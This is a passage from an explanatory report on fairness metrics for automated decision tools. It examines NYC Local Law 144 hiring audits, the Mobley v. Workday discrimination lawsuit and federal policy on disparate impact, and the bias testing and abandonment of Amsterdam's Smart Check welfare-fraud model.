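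When an employer has too little real data, the auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports did so, and in some of them the test had no clear connection to the tool. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for made-up applicants and published the result. Random scores, like the coin toss in earlier examples, put about half of every group above the median, so with enough applicants the ratios come out close to 1.

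The claims made about the audits were often much stronger than the audits supported. One dashboard used a traffic-light system and showed green for every result, though it was based entirely on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, which also audited Harver, said a matching tool had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

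### Applicants of unknown sex

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Another 60 people apply without stating their sex, and the tool selects 6 of them. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratio.

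| Who the 60 are | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio of the group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.84 (women) |
| 30 men and 30 women, 3 selected from each | 53/130 ≈ 41% | 45/130 ≈ 35% | 0.85 (women) |
| All women | 50/100 = 50% | 48/160 = 30% | 0.60 (women) |
| All men | 56/160 = 35% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.83 (men) |

If the 60 are evenly split, the published figure is about right. If they are all women, the ratio falls to 0.60, and if they are all men, men have the lower rate. Even with a less extreme split, if the tool selects 10% of both the men and the women among the 60, the women's ratio drops below 0.8 once 36 of the 60 are women.

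A reader of a real audit knows even less, because the law does not require the employer to report how many of the uncounted applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the widest possible range. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are missing from the count, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

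The low end is the group's selection rate if all the missing people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them, and the high end is the rate if it selected every one. Dividing both ends by the published rate of the most selected group gives the range for the group's ratio. In the example, the women's rate could be from 42/160 to 102/160, so their ratio could be from about 0.53 to 1.28.

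On this worst-case calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. The calculation assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which the researchers say is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%, but their reading of other research suggests that this is unlikely too. The true share is therefore unknown, and a published ratio of 0.84 with many missing applicants is weak evidence of the tool's actual ratio. In the example, the tool selected 46% of the people who stated their sex and only 10% of the 60 who didn't, which is a reason to find out who those 60 were.

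### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received only two complaints about these tools during the period, Hoodline (2026) reports. This low count doesn't show that applicants were satisfied, because most test calls failed to reach the department and applicants rarely know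 that software has scored them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One company may account for several of these. Part of the reason for the gap is that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the relevant expertise.

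Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The city therefore checked only employers that had made at least some visible effort to comply. Neither count covers the much larger number of employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of the published audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt write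 for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from tougher enforcement, but their account broadly matches the law firm's.

Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the State Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the auditors are right, the city relied on complaints partly by choice.

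Sam Levine took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, and a bill from May 2026 would create an AI office with its own complaint portal. It is unclear whether any of this had led to a penalty under Local Law 144 by the end of November 2026. In mid-2025 Gerchick's team knew of no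 enforcement action, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare.

### A bad metric or a bad law?

The law and its enforcement seem mostly to blame for this record, rather than the fairness metric. The impact ratio did not cause employers to withhold audits, and its formula doesn't require anyone to combine unrelated employers, invent applicants or ignore those who left a box blank. The ratio would give an applicant useful information if it were calculated from one employer's complete data at the cutoff that employer really uses. Reports that clients paid for audits and then didn't publish them also suggest that the ratio can be informative, since companies have little reason to hide a meaningless number. But those reports are second-hand, and Wright and colleagues note that even a good ratio could conceivably be used against an employer in court, so caution alone might explain why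 some audits weren't published.

Even if every employer published complete and honest impact ratios, the ratios would not show whether a tool's scores have anything to do with the job. The choice of metric also made the worst audits possible, because an auditor can produce impact ratios from random numbers without examining the tool. An auditor could not show that a tool predicts job performance this way. Better rules could fix the missing data and the pooling, but they would have to require another kind of evidence to address validity.

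There is less evidence that the law made unfair tools look legitimate. Vendors tried to use it that way, with their green dashboards and passes. But trained students with half an hour to search usually couldn't find an audit, so most applicants have probably never seen one and can't have been reassured by it. The employers who buy the software are the more likely audience, and none of these studies tested what they believe. Press coverage had also turned negative by 2024, when journalists wrote that the law had "largely failed" and that everyone ignored it. Critics drew much of their evidence from the mandatory disclosures. Without those disclosures, nobody outside these companies could have calculated that half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.8.

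Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers dropped the tools in response to the law, even without enforcement. One company told the Cornell researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly the people who now read their applications treat them, and Local Law 144 does not require impact ratios for human recruiters.

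## Mobley v. Workday: disparity statistics as evidence in court

Local Law 144 makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no penalty for a bad one. In a discrimination lawsuit, a bad ratio can help an applicant win damages, but only as the first part of a longer argument. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco, is the most prominent attempt to make that argument against hiring software. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

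### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He sued Workday on February 21, 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday platforms since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched work he was already doing for the same company on contract.

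A run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. In 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to testimony that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. If each of 100 applications had that chance of success, independently of the others, an applicant would get no offers about 0.04% of the time. If the chance was 2%, as it could easily be for popular jobs, it would happen 13% of the time. Neither figure would link the rejections to race, age or disability, so a plaintiff needs to compare outcomes between groups.

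### Can a software vendor be liable?

Workday first argued that it only supplies software. US employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that the court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He amended the complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave its software their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true.

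Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but doesn't tell them it does so. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable if the vendor wasn't. She also wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Critics of predictive policing complained that a police chief could point to a machine instead of justifying a decision, and Lin's ruling makes that harder to do in hiring.

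Judge Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for a collective action on the age claims, which let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

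Three more plaintiffs joined the case with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law, and on June 22, 2026 Lin let most of the disputed additions proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that California law can apply to applicants who live outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, and did not rule on its merits.

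The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Three steps, of which a disparity is the first

Disparate impact law goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performing the jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even without any intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. A case that gets past the early stages now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out before arguing for a narrow reading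 of each:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another protected characteristic.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A fairness metric helps with the first step and part of the third. The second step concerns validity, the issue that decided *Griggs*. Duke Power could have won with the same disparity if the diploma and the test had predicted good work. Age claims work somewhat differently, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

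The four-fifths rule is not the test at any of these steps. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for their own enforcement. The same guidelines say that a gap too small to break the rule can still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and that a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court called it no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Judges often ask instead whether chance could explain the gap, and two invented employers show how far apart the answers can be:

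| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Easily |
| Large | 50,000 of 100,000 | 47,000 of 100,000 | 0.94 | Almost certainly not |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its figures would probably give a plaintiff little useful evidence. The large employer passes comfortably, yet 3,000 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. A court might still consider a gap of three percentage points too small to matter in practice, but the ratio of 0.94 would not settle the question.

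A good ratio for the whole selection process does not protect an employer from a claim about one stage of it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first stage in choosing supervisors. Of the candidates who identified themselves as Black, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates and 35 of the 259 white ones, so the promotion rate for Black candidates was about 1.7 times the rate for white candidates. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the favourable final result was no defence. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for people whom an unjustified exam had already excluded. The dissenters argued that a disparate impact claim is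 about groups, so the result for the group should count.

Under *Teal*, an employer could adjust its later interviews until the final numbers balanced and still have to justify the software that made the first cut, so a good overall impact ratio may not clear it. The precedent applies less clearly if recruiters are free to ignore the software's rating, because nobody in *Teal* could advance without passing the exam. Combined figures can also hide disparities. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in the aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

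### What Workday's tests could answer

Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The first half of that defence resembles PredPol's argument that its software used no data on race. Mobley's résumé lists his graduation from Morehouse in 1995. A reader can infer his sex, probable race and approximate age from that, but this does not show that Workday's software does. The plaintiffs also allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and can reproduce their biases, which Workday disputes.

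The second half depends on what the company tested. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A test could compare how often each group gets a "strong" rating. Close rates would be evidence against a disparity in the tested data, and a plaintiff would have trouble with the first step. But the rates could differ for another employer with other jobs and settings. Close rates also would not show that people rated "strong" do the job better, or that no alternative would work as well with less impact. The company may have studied these questions too, but its public statement refers only to harm to protected groups.

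The plaintiffs can't simply check Workday's bias-testing data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it because Workday's lawyers curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, since its contracts say the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But it did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to PYMNTS.

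A reasonable argument for the privilege is that companies may look harder for problems if a bad result won't automatically become evidence for the other side. But the privilege also lets Workday tell the public that it tests rigorously while the people suing it cannot see the tests. At trial, a party generally cannot rely on privileged material and also withhold it, so Workday will probably have to disclose the tests if it wants to use them to support its case.

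In its November filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday mostly disputes the link between its software and the rejections. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

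These are one side's arguments, but the last one suggests a useful comparison between employers with the feature on and similar employers with it off. Suppose that with the feature on, 10% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants reach an interview. If the rates are the same with it off, the software is probably not the cause of the gap. If they are 10% and 9%, it may well be. Declarations that everyone was rejected cannot distinguish these cases, because most applicants are rejected everywhere. Distinguishing them would require interview rates by group from hundreds of employers, data that Workday says it does not control.

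Workday's position as a vendor also complicates the second step. Whether a rating is job-related depends on the job, and the proposed classes cover thousands of openings at hundreds of employers. Workday argues that this makes the claims too varied to try together. If Lin agrees, the case could break up into individual suits that few rejected applicants could afford, without anyone calculating whether the tools have a disparate impact.

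### The federal government changes sides

In 2024 the EEOC backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed. It cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

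On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent the EEOC a memo about the agency's guidelines, including those containing the four-fifths rule. The office concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office argues that since nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, a rule that punishes disparities pushes employers towards quotas.

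It does not propose to abolish the three steps, but its reading makes each of them much harder for a plaintiff:

- Plaintiffs have to show from the start of a case that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Tests and other selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability.
- An alternative has to be equally effective, including on cost, and if that is reasonably debatable the employer wins.

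On this reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination, and the office still allows statistics as one piece of that evidence.

Defenders of disparate impact can answer from *Griggs*, where the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not save a practice that works as a barrier. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and imposed its new test on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but it is hard to reconcile with what the Court wrote or with the statute Congress passed in 1991. The argument also fits software badly, because a model trained on past hires can produce a disparity that nobody intended, and Lin has already rejected the claims of intent against Workday. The office has stronger support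 in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act in much the same way, and the Court could do so again.

For now the memo binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect defendants to use the memo's arguments. If courts accepted those arguments, the race and sex claims against Workday would be unlikely to succeed, since a tool that compares résumés with job postings has at least a plausible connection to the job. The age claims might be unaffected, because the office sets age discrimination aside on the ground that the Constitution treats age differently from race.

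### State law as the fallback

State disparate impact claims also survive the memo, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). That makes Lin's June ruling more important, because it allows applicants from anywhere to use California law against a company based there. Under California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, relevant evidence in a claim includes whether anti-bias testing was done, its quality and scope, and what the employer did about the results. A bare statement that a tool passed should therefore carry little weight.

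Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, under a law passed before the federal retreat. Connecticut's SB 5, effective October 2026, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A disparity alone does not settle a discrimination claim in any of these states.

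### What critics of the metrics would lose

The federal government and the critics of fairness metrics both distrust disparity statistics, but for opposite reasons. The critics think people use a good ratio to excuse too much, while the Office of Legal Counsel thinks a bad ratio is weak evidence of discrimination. Many of the critics would rather ask whether a tool measures anything relevant to the job. The office wants to remove employers' duty to answer that question with a validation study when a ratio is bad, and complains that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study. So critics who welcomed the end of the four-fifths rule would also lose the main federal demand for evidence of validity.

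The memo also creates legal risk for vendors that repair a model after a bad result. It says that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Read literally, that could cover what HireVue and pymetrics did when they removed features correlated with race until a model passed. *Ricci* itself is less restrictive, because the Court said employers may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparities.

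If they stop, vendors will have fewer good ratios to advertise, which critics might welcome. But applicants would have to use employers' raw records for the first step of their case, and the EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to keep the records needed for this.

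## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare system abandoned after fairness testing

Workday's bias tests are privileged, so the people suing the company have to argue without them. Amsterdam was more open about Smart Check, its model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. When the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that the reporters know of. Lighthouse published its findings with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in June 2025.

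### After the benefits scandal

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of possible fraudsters, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

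According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city meant Smart Check to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first reading, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The model could not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register,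 says that one employee would check each application the model flagged, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

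The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in that data. The city admitted that labeling a case as having deserved investigation was partly subjective, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

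### Sharing out the mistakes

The city defined fairness as an equal false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, this divides the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group by everyone in the group. These are the figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
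| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute, but here the developer chose the measure that made its own model look biased. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do real harm, so the burden should be the same for each group. They rejected the share of flags that were mistaken because they thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

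That is a serious argument, but even with a perfect result on the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The rates in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. With those base rates, if the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been about 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants.

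### The first test and the correction

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

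The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they automate a process. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model therefore did not simply reproduce the caseworkers' pattern, although copying the prejudices of past decision-makers is a common explanation for bias in models trained on their decisions. The model may still have learned prejudices from the investigations that supplied its training labels.

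To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The team could count each of those 40 Western applicants as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 non-Western applicants as 0.83. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, each Western applicant would count as 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. In the reweighted data, half of each group would warrant investigation. An input that had predicted this only because it was more common among non-Western applicants would lose its predictive value.

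On the test data this worked. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the correction had side effects:

- The gap between the groups in the share of mistaken flags grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.
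- The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap widened. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. He added that biases against such groups would be hard to detect.

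### The bias changes direction

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applicants. The pilot ran from April to July or August according to the city's accounts, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

| Stage | By nationality, more likely to be wrongly flagged | By sex, more likely to be wrongly flagged |
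|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, test data | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

It is not clear why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have fitted the applicants of 2021 and 2022 and overcorrected for those of 2023, or the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the rates were 20% and 24.4% instead, the relative gap would be the same, but a fair model would produce one at least that large only about 3% of the time.

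That may help explain why the city's account of the bias is milder than the journalists'. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive because the evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

The accounts of the model's performance are harder to reconcile. According to the city's page, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a real problem than when caseworkers chose the cases. Lighthouse also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading during the pilot, which would have left no human decisions on the same applications to compare it with. According to Pulitzer Center, a human also reviewed each application. If the model did fully replace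 the first reading, both conclusions about its performance rest on a comparison with a different period, and neither is very secure.

The training data gave reason to expect an increase in investigations. Suppose 70 of 1,000 new applications warrant investigation, and the model makes errors at the rates it originally did for Dutch applicants. It would correctly flag about 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. In total, it would flag 27% of applicants, nearly four times the caseworkers' 7%. A higher cutoff could have fixed this, as Lighthouse notes, but it would not necessarily have fixed the reversed bias.

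### What the recipients objected to

Before the pilot, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but the Participation Council had not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

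openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

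The city responded to the first objection by dropping age and reducing the number of inputs. Changing the inputs could not address the other two objections, which were about whether the city should score applicants at all. The letter came two months before the test that revealed the bias against migrants, so it was not a reaction to those error rates.

Officials could partly answer the concern about proportionality, because they were looking for serious errors as well as fraud, and an applicant who is overpaid by mistake can end up in debt. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. But the members had practical reasons for objecting. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to address living costs that had outpaced benefits,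 the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the tool carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He said afterwards that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. The team had wanted about another year to refine the model, but de Koning conceded that the city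 could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. The council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Both have a point, because the city demanded near-certainty from the model but has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. A 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards in the human process. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice,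 and the department does not ask about or record religion or origin. These may help, but none measures how often caseworkers wrongly flag each group, and not recording religion or origin makes some disparities harder to find.

Van der Vliet was not surprised by either result. She said that recipients had always called the existing system discriminatory.

### Did the fairness work keep the project alive?

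De Zwart argues that the city used every tool that responsible-AI advocates recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On this view, the fairness work gave officials a reason to continue. The timeline partly supports him. After the first test, the team knew that the project would be over if it could not correct the bias. The reweighted results removed that obstacle, and de Koning told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The pilot ended 20 months after the recipients asked the city to stop.

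The good result also stayed in Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register after the evidence no longer supported it. Before the pilot, the city wrote there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still contains both claims.

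Yet cities that do no fairness testing are not obviously quicker to abandon their systems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only under outside pressure. Without fairness tests, Amsterdam might well have put the first version into use because of its projected savings. Officials were determined to try the system, and the tests probably led them to abandon it sooner. The tests could have kept the project going longer only if officials would otherwise have listened to the Participation Council, and there is little sign that they would have. The city council could not have stopped the project earlier either, because its members learned of it only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

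The testing also had a drawback that better statistics could not have removed. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. Amsterdam's tests on old applications were harmless, but the results were wrong about the corrected model, and the city found that out by using the model on people who needed money.

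If the pilot had produced equal false positive shares, the recipients' objection would have been just as strong, but officials would have had a better argument for ignoring it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified, which "you cannot put into a checkbox". Others have since raised the same question nationally. Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments, and van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

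Amsterdam's welfare recipients got the outcome they had asked for, although the city said it acted because of the risk of discrimination. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

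## Experiments on whether people accept discrimination more readily from algorithms

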